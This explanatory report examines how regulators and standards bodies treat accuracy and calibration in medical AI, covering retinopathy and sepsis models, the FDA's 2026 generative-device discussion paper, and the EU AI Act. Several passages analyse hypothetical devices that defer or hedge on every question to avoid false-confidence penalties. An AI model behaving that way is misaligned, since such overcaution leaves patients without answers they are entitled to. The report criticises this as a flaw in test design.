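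These were hospital patients, many of whom already had eye disease, so the result does not show how often IDx-DR would return no grade in a typical American clinic. Missing grades can also increase referrals. If the hospital had referred everyone without a grade as well as everyone graded moderate or severe, it would have referred 472 of the 875 patients, or 54%. The same rule in the American trial would have referred 32%.

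Patients without a grade differed systematically from those IDx-DR graded. The graded patients had an average age of 46, compared with 61 for those whose photographs the system rejected. It graded only 32% of the patients whose pupils staff measured at under 3 millimetres. Staff failed to get a full set of images from 37% of the patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, more than three times the overall rate. Accuracy figures that leave out ungraded patients would therefore apply to a younger group with healthier eyes.

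### When the reference standard is uncertain

The German results also show why the FDA asks about uncertainty in the reference standard, the best available evidence of a patient's true condition. Hunfeld and colleagues compared IDx-DR with an ophthalmologist's examination through widened pupils. The two agreed on severity for 54.2% of graded patients. IDx-DR gave a more severe grade for 41.0% and a milder one for 4.8%.

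Some of the apparent overestimates could reflect disease that the ophthalmologists missed. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33% to 73% of the cases that a photographic standard identified. But missed disease probably doesn't explain all of them, because when ophthalmologists in the German study graded the same photographs as IDx-DR, the system still gave the more severe grade in 43.6% of the cases that both could assess.

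A device's measured sensitivity can depend on the grading rules, even with the same patients and photographs. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% under one set of rules and 68% under another. A confidence interval around either figure would not reflect this difference, because it accounts only for uncertainty from sampling patients.

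Calibration also depends on the reference standard. Suppose a device reports 80% confidence that each of 100 patients has a disease. If one set of rules classes 80 of them as diseased and another classes 60, the device is calibrated under the first and overconfident under the second. A manufacturer that reports calibration therefore needs to name the standard it used, and a doctor who works with different rules cannot assume the reported calibration applies.

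### Two sepsis models

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, gives doctors less time to act than retinopathy does. Hospitals want to predict it early, but frequent false alarms can lead staff to ignore the warnings. Two well-known sepsis models report a risk score, so calibration matters more for them than for IDx-DR.

Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, built the Epic Sepsis Model into its software, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it although the FDA had not authorised it. The model repeatedly calculates a score for each hospital patient. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays (about 7%).

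The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709 (67%). Only 12% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight to find one case.

Wong and colleagues also found poor calibration. Recalibration could have corrected the scores, but it would not have caught more cases for the same number of alerts.

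Those results apply to Epic's original model. In 2022 Epic released a revised version that hospitals can train on their own records. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, reports an AUROC of 0.62 for the original model when only scores from before each patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted. Discrimination fell to about the level of chance when the analysis also excluded scores from after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. The model seems to have relied partly on signs of the doctors' own suspicion, such as the tests they ordered, and a score can be well calibrated on such data without giving doctors new information.

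The FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, in April 2024. It combines up to 22 measurements, including blood markers of infection and inflammation, to estimate the risk that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. The doctor sees a score and one of four risk bands: low, medium, high or very high. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues describe its development in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (2024). In 698 patients from hospitals that had not supplied the development data, the score's AUROC was 0.81.

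The gap between 0.81 and 0.63 does not measure how much better the newer model is. The ImmunoScore is for patients whose doctors already suspect an infection, while the Epic model scored nearly everyone in hospital. The two studies also defined sepsis differently and used different prediction windows. A fair comparison would run both models on the same patients at the same moment.

Risk bands are simpler but less detailed than scores. They have the same hard cutoffs as the groups in an uncertainty wrapper, but they are easier to check than a score with 100 possible values because each band contains more patients. If 200 patients fall in the "high" band and 60 of them have sepsis, the observed risk is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 37%. A manufacturer that prints this range beside the label reports a performance result as a confidence output, much as the wrapper does.

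The percentage would need rechecking in each new hospital. If the band raises the odds of sepsis by the same factor everywhere, a band that means 30% where one patient in five has sepsis would mean about 16% where one in ten has it. The screen would still show "high" in both places. The draft recommends that manufacturers who rely on monitoring after sale include a plan to track such changes. The FDA generally does not require such a plan for devices that enter the market as equivalents of older ones, but it can require one for a new type of device.

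## The FDA's proposal for generative medical devices

A sepsis model gives each patient a score or a risk band, which a hospital can later compare with what happened, but a device built on a large language model answers in sentences. A patient who describes a rash might be told that it is probably poison ivy, and might get a firmer answer by rewording the question. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026, sets out possible ways to evaluate such products, including one that would test calibration directly and count false confidence as a safety failure.

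The paper sets no requirements and is neither draft nor final guidance, which gives it even less standing than the January 2025 draft on predictive devices. The FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to act on the paper. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, puts formal policy several months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, followed by an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance documents years later.

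The agency also has little experience with these products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative device. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a partial exception, UpDoc, which was cleared in December 2025. It uses a language model to converse but follows a fixed protocol. Covington adds that the FDA does not settle which generative functions count as medical devices. The test might therefore never apply to a general-purpose chatbot that someone asks about chest pain.

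### Two axes of risk

The FDA would rate each function on two axes, the first of which is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence. A function may only inform, for example by scoring the risk of future heart disease. It may direct action, for example by strongly recommending emergency care. It may also act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone.

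The second axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy rates low. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or on how to change an insulin dose, rates high even though the device only gives information. Similarly, a device that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

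Adding "talk to your doctor" to an output would not lower the rating. The FDA looks at how far an output steers the patient, and "take four more units of insulin tonight, and talk to your doctor" is still an instruction to take insulin. The disclaimer also has no discrimination as a confidence output, because it appears with right and wrong answers alike.

The FDA is considering whether patient-facing functions are riskier because patients may be unable to check the answers themselves. It would also assess whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general facts about a drug can end with a recommended dose.

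For devices that advise people on how urgently they need care, the FDA would count both too little and too much urgency as errors. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists the harms of needless escalation as unnecessary care, a drain on resources, anxiety for the patient and less trust over time. The loss of trust is also a safety problem, because a patient sent to hospital three times for nothing may stay at home the fourth time. If needless escalation didn't count as an error, a device could also avoid every missed emergency without penalty by sending everyone to hospital.

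### Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation

Developers usually test medical software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the FDA thinks generative devices may have too wide a range of inputs and outputs for this method. It proposes an approach based on how doctors qualify, with examinations first and supervised practice afterwards.

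The examination is a set of benchmarks, which are tests that a manufacturer can run in large numbers without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements. Several of them bear on confidence:

| Element | What the test would probe |
|---|---|
| S.1 Safety-critical recognition and escalation | Needless and missed escalation, and resistance to over-reassuring the patient |
| S.2 Scope maintenance | Whether the device stays within its purpose, with excessive refusal also a failure |
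| S.3 Calibration, uncertainty, clinical deferral | False confidence, especially on contested or outdated information |
| E.4 Communication and comprehension | Among other things, automation bias in users |
| R.1 Robustness, reliability, reproducibility | Whether answers hold up over repeated runs and rewordings |

The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks the device in realistic use. The options, in order of rigour, are to run it on past patients' data, run it alongside real care with its outputs hidden ("shadow deployment"), have trained actors consult it, have clinicians judge its work on real cases, and conduct a prospective study. The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. Which of the ten benchmark elements a device faces would also depend on its intended use and risk, so a manufacturer might be able to argue that S.3 does not apply.

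### What S.3 covers

The title of S.3 and the statement that false confidence is a safety failure come from a summary by Innolitics, a consultancy. Accounts by law firms support the way the tests are grouped. WSGR, for example, describes three basic groups, for safety, clinical proficiency and generalisability, and a fourth for devices that carry out multi-step tasks. It does not mention S.3 or calibration, so Innolitics is the only source for the exact wording.

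As reported, the title combines calibration with expressing uncertainty and clinical deferral, and a device can fail at any one of these separately. A device that reports a disagreement between experts is expressing uncertainty, even if it gives no number. Clinical deferral means abstaining and leaving the question to a clinician. For example, a chatbot could defer at sensible times and still be overconfident whenever it answers.

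This goes much further than the January 2025 draft, but the reported failure covers only overconfidence. A device that hedged every answer would never show false confidence, and the rules against needless escalation and excessive refusal might not catch it. If a patient asks whether two common painkillers are safe together and the device replies that it can't be sure but a pharmacist would know, it has neither sent the patient to hospital nor refused to discuss the subject, so whether the reply fails would depend on the scoring.

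### What a test would need

Innolitics' summary of S.3 includes no measure of calibration and no pass mark. Hall Render reports that manufacturers would fix the scoring rubric, the expert graders and the acceptance criteria before testing. Two manufacturers could therefore test S.3 quite differently unless the FDA or a standards body supplied a common benchmark.

Any version of the test would need questions whose answers experts have agreed on in advance. The FDA wants these experts to be independent of both the device's manufacturer and the model's developer, and would apply the same condition to a language model that did the grading. For a settled question, such as whether two drugs interact, testers can compare the device's stated confidence with its accuracy. If two current guidelines disagree about when to start a treatment, there is no single right answer, so graders would instead have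 to check whether the device reports the disagreement.

The choice of comparator matters most for such questions. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* quotes the agency as suggesting either a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". A panel might agree that the evidence is divided, while a typical doctor confidently recommends one of the treatments. A device that copied the typical doctor would then meet the median-clinician standard but show false confidence when compared with the panel.

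To test for outdated information, the question set must include topics on which the right answer has recently changed. These questions go out of date quickly, and if a guideline changes again and nobody corrects the answer key, the test will mark outdated answers as correct. A model may also have seen public question sets in training. It will then answer them correctly and confidently, and will look better calibrated than it is on new questions. According to WSGR, the FDA asks whether independent organisations could hold test sets in secret.

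Testers would also have to ask each question several times, since a language model can answer the same question differently. Suppose a device replies "safe to combine" in six runs out of ten and "not safe" in four, and claims 95% confidence every time. At most six of the ten replies are right, so testers can tell that the claimed confidence is at least 35 points too high without knowing the correct answer. But repetition does not enlarge the sample of questions. If a device answers 300 questions ten times each without showing false confidence, the rule of three still supports only a claim that fewer than about 1% of such questions would trigger it.

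The last requirement is a score that penalises false certainty and needless deferral. For a device that states percentages, the Brier score penalises both overstated and understated confidence. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the device states a confidence of $c$, the expected score is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on the reported confidence $c$, so the device scores best when $c$ equals $p$. Overstating confidence by ten points carries the same penalty as understating it by ten.

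For a device that answers in words or defers, graders must count the two errors separately and decide how to weigh them. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, a panel considers 800 answerable and 200 too contested or too lacking in detail for a firm answer. The first device in the table below answers everything firmly and gets 80 of the answerable questions wrong. The third defers on 170 of the doubtful questions and 80 of the answerable ones, and gets 30 of the remaining answerable ones wrong. The last two columns give penalty points, with one point for each needless deferral.

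| Device | Cases of false certainty | Needless deferrals | Penalty if false certainty costs 5 | Penalty if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers firmly | 280 | 0 | 1,400 | 5,600 |
| Always defers | 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Defers selectively | 60 | 80 | 380 | 1,280 |

A test that counted only false certainty would give the best score to the device that never answers. With a penalty of 5 for false certainty, the selective device scores best, but with any penalty above 12, the device that never answers does. A manufacturer that picks a heavy penalty to look cautious could therefore reward a useless product. Separate limits on each type of error would prevent this. The limits could vary with the second risk axis, so that a device advising on insulin would have a stricter limit on false certainty than one advising on rashes.

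Benchmarks of this kind leave out the patient's side of the exchange. Actors playing patients could press the device for a plain yes or no, to test whether it still reports justified uncertainty. Shadow deployment would test the device's calibration on real patients' questions, but not how patients respond to a deferral, because they never see the device's output.

### The finished device and the model inside it

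The FDA would apply these tests to the finished device as the manufacturer intends to sell it, and a good result for the underlying foundation model would not be enough. WSGR lists prompts, retrieval (the step that fetches documents for the model to use), guardrails, workflow and the user interface as factors that affect a device's performance. All of them can also change its confidence outputs. An instruction to be brief and reassuring could remove hedges that the model would otherwise include. Retrieval could supply a superseded guideline, which the device then repeats as current. The interface could show only the first lines of an answer and hide doubt expressed at the end.

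The manufacturer may know little about the model, since another company often owns it. The FDA therefore asks whether model developers should be able to send it confidential information in a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". With the developer's permission, a manufacturer could refer to the file in its application, and FDA reviewers could read it without the manufacturer seeing the contents. Hall Render's list of possible contents includes the origin of the training data, known failures, results on health benchmarks and for subgroups, and commitments about updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to prove that its own device was safe and effective.

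A developer could put calibration results in such a file, but the results would describe the model alone. For S.3, the commitments about updates may be more useful. A new version of the model can change a device's calibration even if the manufacturer changes nothing, and the manufacturer can rerun the test only if it knows about the change. Innolitics asked the FDA in 2024 whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to catch unannounced changes. The FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful.

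The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. For calibration, this would work only if the monitoring identified which confident answers were wrong. Independent clinicians could find these errors by reviewing samples of real conversations, which is one of the FDA's suggestions, but software that tracked only changes in patients' questions would miss them. Innolitics, which helps companies bring such devices to market, strongly favours the exchange, partly because it would cut those companies' costs before launch.

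### The comments

The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, supports the two axes. It agrees with the FDA about "talk to your doctor" and wants the risk criteria to count the harm from both needless and missed escalation. However, it argues that the line between informing and directing is too vague, and that manufacturers could place similar devices differently. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples.

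The Chamber also opposes treating a function as riskier simply because patients use it. In its view, information for a patient to discuss at a future appointment differs greatly from a recommendation to change a medicine immediately. The distinction is fair, but it depends on the patient waiting for the appointment, and a confidently worded answer could make waiting seem unnecessary.

The Chamber prefers tests that measure performance on specific tasks to a general finding of "competency". It wants evaluations to identify where a system is reliable, where it is not, and what uncertainties remain. Testing by task suits S.3, because a device may be calibrated on drug interactions but overconfident about rashes. But a manufacturer could satisfy the Chamber by reporting performance uncertainty to the FDA, even if the device still gave every patient equally firm answers.

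Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the safety and performance of these devices to be the responsibility of technology companies, who they say are best equipped to evaluate them. Holding developers accountable would give them a strong reason to avoid false confidence. It could also encourage them to build devices that defer too often, since a deferral passes the decision, and possibly the blame, to a doctor.

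## The EU AI Act's accuracy provisions

The doctors' and hospitals' groups that want technology companies to be responsible for generative devices are asking for something close to the EU's existing rules for high-risk AI. The AI Act puts most duties on the provider, which develops an AI system and places it on the market. The deployer, such as a hospital or bank that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions and monitor performance. A provider that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

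A system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as law enforcement, education and credit scoring. Annex I lists EU product laws, and a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect a melanoma detector to qualify under Annex I as a medical device. Most providers may assess their own compliance if they keep the documents to prove it.

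### What the provider must declare

In one sentence, *Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. The provider must declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The rest of the article covers faults, back-ups, attacks and systems that keep learning after sale. The article sets no minimum accuracy, names no metric, and does not require a system to report a confidence for any output.

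Article 13 of the AI Act requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the accuracy deployers can expect, any foreseeable circumstances that could change it, and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups. "Where applicable", they must also describe any technical capability the system has to explain its output and include information that helps deployers interpret that output. An explanation of a confidence score would belong with this information, but only if the system shows a score.

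Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers have to enable awareness of the bias, and that providers and deployers bear unequal responsibility under the Act for reducing it. A warning in the manual may be enough to make a doctor aware that people trust machines too readily, but it would not help the doctor decide which results to doubt.

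Annex IV of the EU AI Act (European Parliament and Council, 2024) lists what the technical documentation for the authorities must contain. The provider must record the test data, metrics and test logs, and the people responsible must date and sign the test reports. The provider must also justify its choice of metrics and state the system's expected accuracy, both overall and for the groups on whom it intends the system to be used. The documentation must also describe the system's expected "output quality", a phrase broad enough to include calibration but which doesn't name it.

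All of these provisions concern measured performance. A provider could truthfully declare an accuracy of 80% for the component in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, and deployers would not learn that the component was overconfident at every level.

### Accuracy as ability to do the task

In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of answers that are right. The Commission defines it more broadly in its request to the European standards bodies, quoted by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, as the system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". The Commission warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy and says that an assessment of accuracy must take account of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

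This definition makes the provider's statement of the intended purpose very important. The provider of a detector that sorts moles into "refer" and "do not refer" might report the share of melanomas it finds and the share of healthy people it refers needlessly. Those figures would miss part of the task for a system that estimates risk. Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of defaulting on a loan. If the model gives 1,000 applicants a 5% risk and 100 of them default, its estimates are too low by a factor of two, even if it ranks the applicants perfectly. The model is badly calibrated, which also makes it inaccurate under the Commission's definition.

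### Whether the Act implies a duty to calibrate

The best argument for an implied duty combines that definition with Articles 13 and 14. A doctor who sees "melanoma, 0.71" will naturally read it as a 71% chance. If only 40% of the moles with that score are melanomas, the doctor cannot interpret the output correctly, however carefully the manual describes the system's overall accuracy. The recital behind Article 13 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) supports this reading, since it says deployers should be able to comprehend a system's "strengths and limitations", and an overstated score hides a limitation.

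The requirement that systems perform consistently throughout their lifecycle strengthens the argument, because calibration can drift while the share of correct answers barely changes. The duty to disclose foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy strengthens it too. A provider can foresee that the same score will mean a lower risk in clinics where melanoma is rarer, and deployers probably couldn't use the score appropriately without being told this.

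However, a provider can answer most of this well by stating in the instructions that the score ranks images by suspicion and is not a probability. This gives the doctor the information needed to avoid misreading the number, without the provider calibrating it. The provider could also remove the number from the screen and show only "refer". Article 13 requires outputs that deployers can interpret, and "refer" is easy to interpret.

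The Act's silence is weaker evidence against the duty than it looks. Article 13 does go into detail, even requiring the instructions to cover hardware needs and the system's expected lifetime. But EU product laws deliberately set out the results to achieve and leave the technical methods to standards. The Act doesn't name sensitivity either, and nobody would conclude that the provider of a melanoma detector may ignore it.

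The argument therefore holds only for some systems. If a system's intended purpose is to estimate a probability, calibration is part of the task, and Article 15 seems to require an appropriate level of it. If a system shows a score that deployers will take for a probability, the provider must either calibrate the score or explain what it means. Neither point implies a duty to produce a confidence output. A provider that wants to avoid questions about calibration can report only a category, much as the maker of a yes-or-no device can under the FDA's draft guidance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no case law or official guidelines on what level of accuracy is appropriate, so this reading remains untested.

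The European Commission could add calibration results to the required documentation without a new law. Under Article 11 of the Act, it may amend Annex IV when technical progress makes this necessary for assessing compliance. Authorities would then see the results, although the deployer might not.

### Four choices about a melanoma detector

Even if everyone agreed on the duty, providers would still be largely free to choose how to measure performance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that look technical but depend on judgements about which harms matter most. They begin with a skin cancer app whose makers claim "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is rare, and if two people in every 1,000 have it, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is also right 99.8% of the time.

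The provider has to choose the metrics. Statistical accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equal errors, although a missed melanoma may be fatal and a false alarm usually leads to a visit to a dermatologist. Recall, or sensitivity, penalises only missed melanomas, and precision penalises only false alarms. A provider could also multiply the number of missed melanomas by a penalty. That assumes a death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which some people reject on ethical grounds.

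If there are several metrics, the provider must decide how to balance them. A common method is the F-score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P+R}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to recall, but not in simple proportion, so an outsider will find it hard to work out the judgement behind the score. For example, two hypothetical detectors might each be tested on a population with 100 melanomas.

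| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 95 | 70 |
| Healthy people referred | 222 | 70 |
| F-score with β = 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| F-score with β = 2 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Detector B is clearly better at one setting, and A is slightly better at the other. The choice between them depends on whether finding 25 more melanomas justifies 152 more needless referrals, which neither score measures. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting the metrics separately, which would let deployers and auditors see the trade-off.

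The choice of test data matters as much. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the share of, say, women or older patients the same in the training and test sets. Stratifying by several characteristics at once requires a very large dataset, so developers may match each characteristic separately and still have few black women in the test set. When a dataset includes several photographs of the same patient, keeping them all in either the training or the test set gives a better estimate of performance on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the properties of the images.

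Finally, somebody has to decide what result is good enough. A detector that replaces yearly checks by a dermatologist should do better than dermatologists. One that supports general practitioners, who now refer patients on their own judgement, might be useful at a lower level of accuracy. If the standard is based on doctors' performance, somebody also has to decide whether to use the average doctor or the best one, and whether the system must meet the standard for every group of patients.

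Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues do not apply this analysis to calibration. Their table of common metrics lists accuracy, precision, recall, the F1-score and AUROC, none of which measures calibration. They consider the model's confidence only as a source of performance uncertainty, which they suggest measuring with conformal prediction. For uncertainty that comes from the sample, they suggest bootstrapping, in which testers repeatedly draw new test sets from the same data and see how much the metric varies.

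Declaring calibration would involve the same four choices. A provider that declared only ECE could attach 99.8% confidence to every answer and make even the program that always answers "no melanoma" look perfect. The acceptable error would also depend on the decision. If doctors refer every mole with a risk above 3%, an average calibration error of five percentage points is larger than the threshold.

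### The search for a harmonised standard

The Act leaves such details mainly to harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write them in a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to a timeline from the Council of the European Union. A second request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, when the high-risk rules were then due to apply. In October 2025 the two organisations adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes these measures as temporary.

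Accuracy is covered by the AI trustworthiness framework series, prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Published accounts disagree about which part covers it because the committee has divided the series differently over time. In February 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, placed accuracy and robustness in Part 2, as do Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. By July, Portail Qualité listed Part 2 as transparency. In August, the German standards body DIN opened separate projects for accuracy and robustness, which makes accuracy Part 4 (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*). DIN's page for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a standard on transparency.

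| Part | Subject | Status in the published records |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft for public comment, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | DIN lists a draft edition dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Public comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project opened 4 August 2026, no draft listed |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project opened 4 August 2026, no draft listed |

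Only a statement of Part 4's scope is public. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the accuracy of AI systems in any sector. It is unclear from this whether the standard will mention calibration. The committee may have earlier work to build on, because ETUC reported in February that the working group had finished revising the old Part 2 and was about to send it to the Commission.

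Part 3, the draft on human oversight, is further along, and its table of contents is public. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists clauses on testing for automation bias, helping overseers interpret outputs and how quickly they need to react. One group of measures covers interventions triggered by an alert, which could be a low confidence value. No heading mentions confidence or calibration. If the testing clause requires providers to observe real users, the tests could show whether a displayed score makes people more or less careful, which would be more useful than a warning about automation bias.

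Three further standards, which Portail Qualité listed as under development in July 2026, deal with measurement for particular kinds of task. Draft prEN 18281 covers evaluation methods for computer vision, and ISO/IEC 23282 covers them for language processing. A new ISO/IEC 4213 will cover classification, regression, clustering and recommendation, whereas the 2022 technical specification of the same number covered only classification. According to ETUC, ISO/IEC 23282 includes requirements on how testers apply metrics. Little beyond the titles of prEN 18281 and the new ISO/IEC 4213 is public, so neither is yet evidence that Europe will require calibration tests.

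Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, suggest that a standard might require calibration curves for probabilistic outputs, the confidence bands used, and the settings of any correction made after training. It could also require systems to log confidence or calibration information, so that investigators could check a system's apparent confidence before an accident. These are their own proposals and do not describe any draft.

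They would let each sector set its own pass marks, since a general standard cannot specify how much error is tolerable in both a retail chatbot and a hospital. In their example, a general standard defines the calibration test, and a clinical one requires confidence to stay calibrated across specified demographic groups. This division seems right because it would stop providers from choosing flattering metrics and let people who understand the harm set the limits. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are less hopeful about the limits. They expect the harmonised standard to prescribe a procedure and leave the difficult choices to providers, because European standards bodies usually avoid hard ethical questions and experts disagree about acceptable error rates.

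### The new dates and the position of medical devices

The delay in the standards has already contributed to a change in the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, cites late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the accuracy duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

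The project for Part 4 began 16 months before the earlier date. In that time the committee has to finish a draft, collect comments and approve the text, and the Commission has to cite it in the Official Journal. The history of EN 18286, the quality management standard, suggests that this is possible but not certain. Its draft failed its first vote in January 2026 and received 1,288 comments, yet by July Portail Qualité listed it as published. The duty applies even if Part 4 is late, and each provider will then have to justify the level of accuracy it considers appropriate.

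The Act still applies directly to medical devices, which are among its Annex I products, so the manufacturer of a melanoma detector that needs an outside assessment has until August 2028 to comply. The manufacturer can combine the documents for the Act and medical device law in one file. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit particular requirements of the Act where a product law already gives equivalent protection. EU device law has its own rules on accuracy and instructions, so the Commission might find parts of Articles 13 and 15 unnecessary for devices. The overall level of protection may not fall, but an argument for calibration based on the wording of those articles would then need a new basis in device law.

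The Act applies indirectly to cars and aircraft. They fall under Section B of Annex I, and the Omnibus confirms that products in that section are for most purposes not directly subject to the Act. Lawmakers will instead write requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 into the laws for each sector, and EASA's proposed rules come from this process. Article 15's accuracy requirement therefore does not apply directly to a pedestrian detector in a car.

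### General-purpose models

Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model counts as a system under the Act only once someone builds it into one. Separate duties for providers of such models began on 2 August 2025. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission's guidelines cover models that can generate language and were trained using more than 10²³ arithmetic operations.

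Article 53 requires the provider to document the model for the authorities, give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out the minimum content of the documentation, including the model's tasks, its design and how the provider trained it. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

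Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Unlike Article 15, Article 55 contains no accuracy duty. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in how both articles handle robustness and cybersecurity.

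The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk and concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A model that gives the wrong dose of a common medicine with complete confidence can do real harm, but this is not the kind of harm the chapter mainly addresses. Neither the two articles nor the Code requires a model to state its confidence or its provider to publish calibration results, though a provider may include such results in its evaluations.

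The position changes when a company builds the model into a high-risk system. Suppose a start-up uses a large language model to triage emergency patients, a use listed in Annex III. The start-up becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must declare the system's accuracy, explain its outputs and enable human oversight. The model's developer keeps its own duties under Article 53, but the minimum information it must give the start-up covers matters such as the model's architecture, input formats and training data, and does not include calibration test results.

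The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The start-up could use this agreement to ask for calibration results or the model's internal probabilities, though it may have little bargaining power against a large developer. Either way, it would have to test the finished tool on patients like its own.

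A hospital can acquire the same duties without writing any software. If it takes a general chatbot that is not high-risk and uses it to rank emergency patients, it changes the chatbot's intended purpose and legally becomes its provider. The hospital must then answer for the accuracy of a model it did not train and may not be able to inspect. But Article 15 imposes no duty on anyone when a patient at home asks the same chatbot whether a chest pain can wait until morning, unless the chatbot's provider intended it for a use that the Act classes as high-risk.

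## How well general-purpose models report confidence

A patient who asks a chatbot whether chest pain can wait until morning usually gets a few sentences with no confidence score. Researchers can still extract one using several methods, which measure different things and need different kinds of access to the model.

### Where the number comes from

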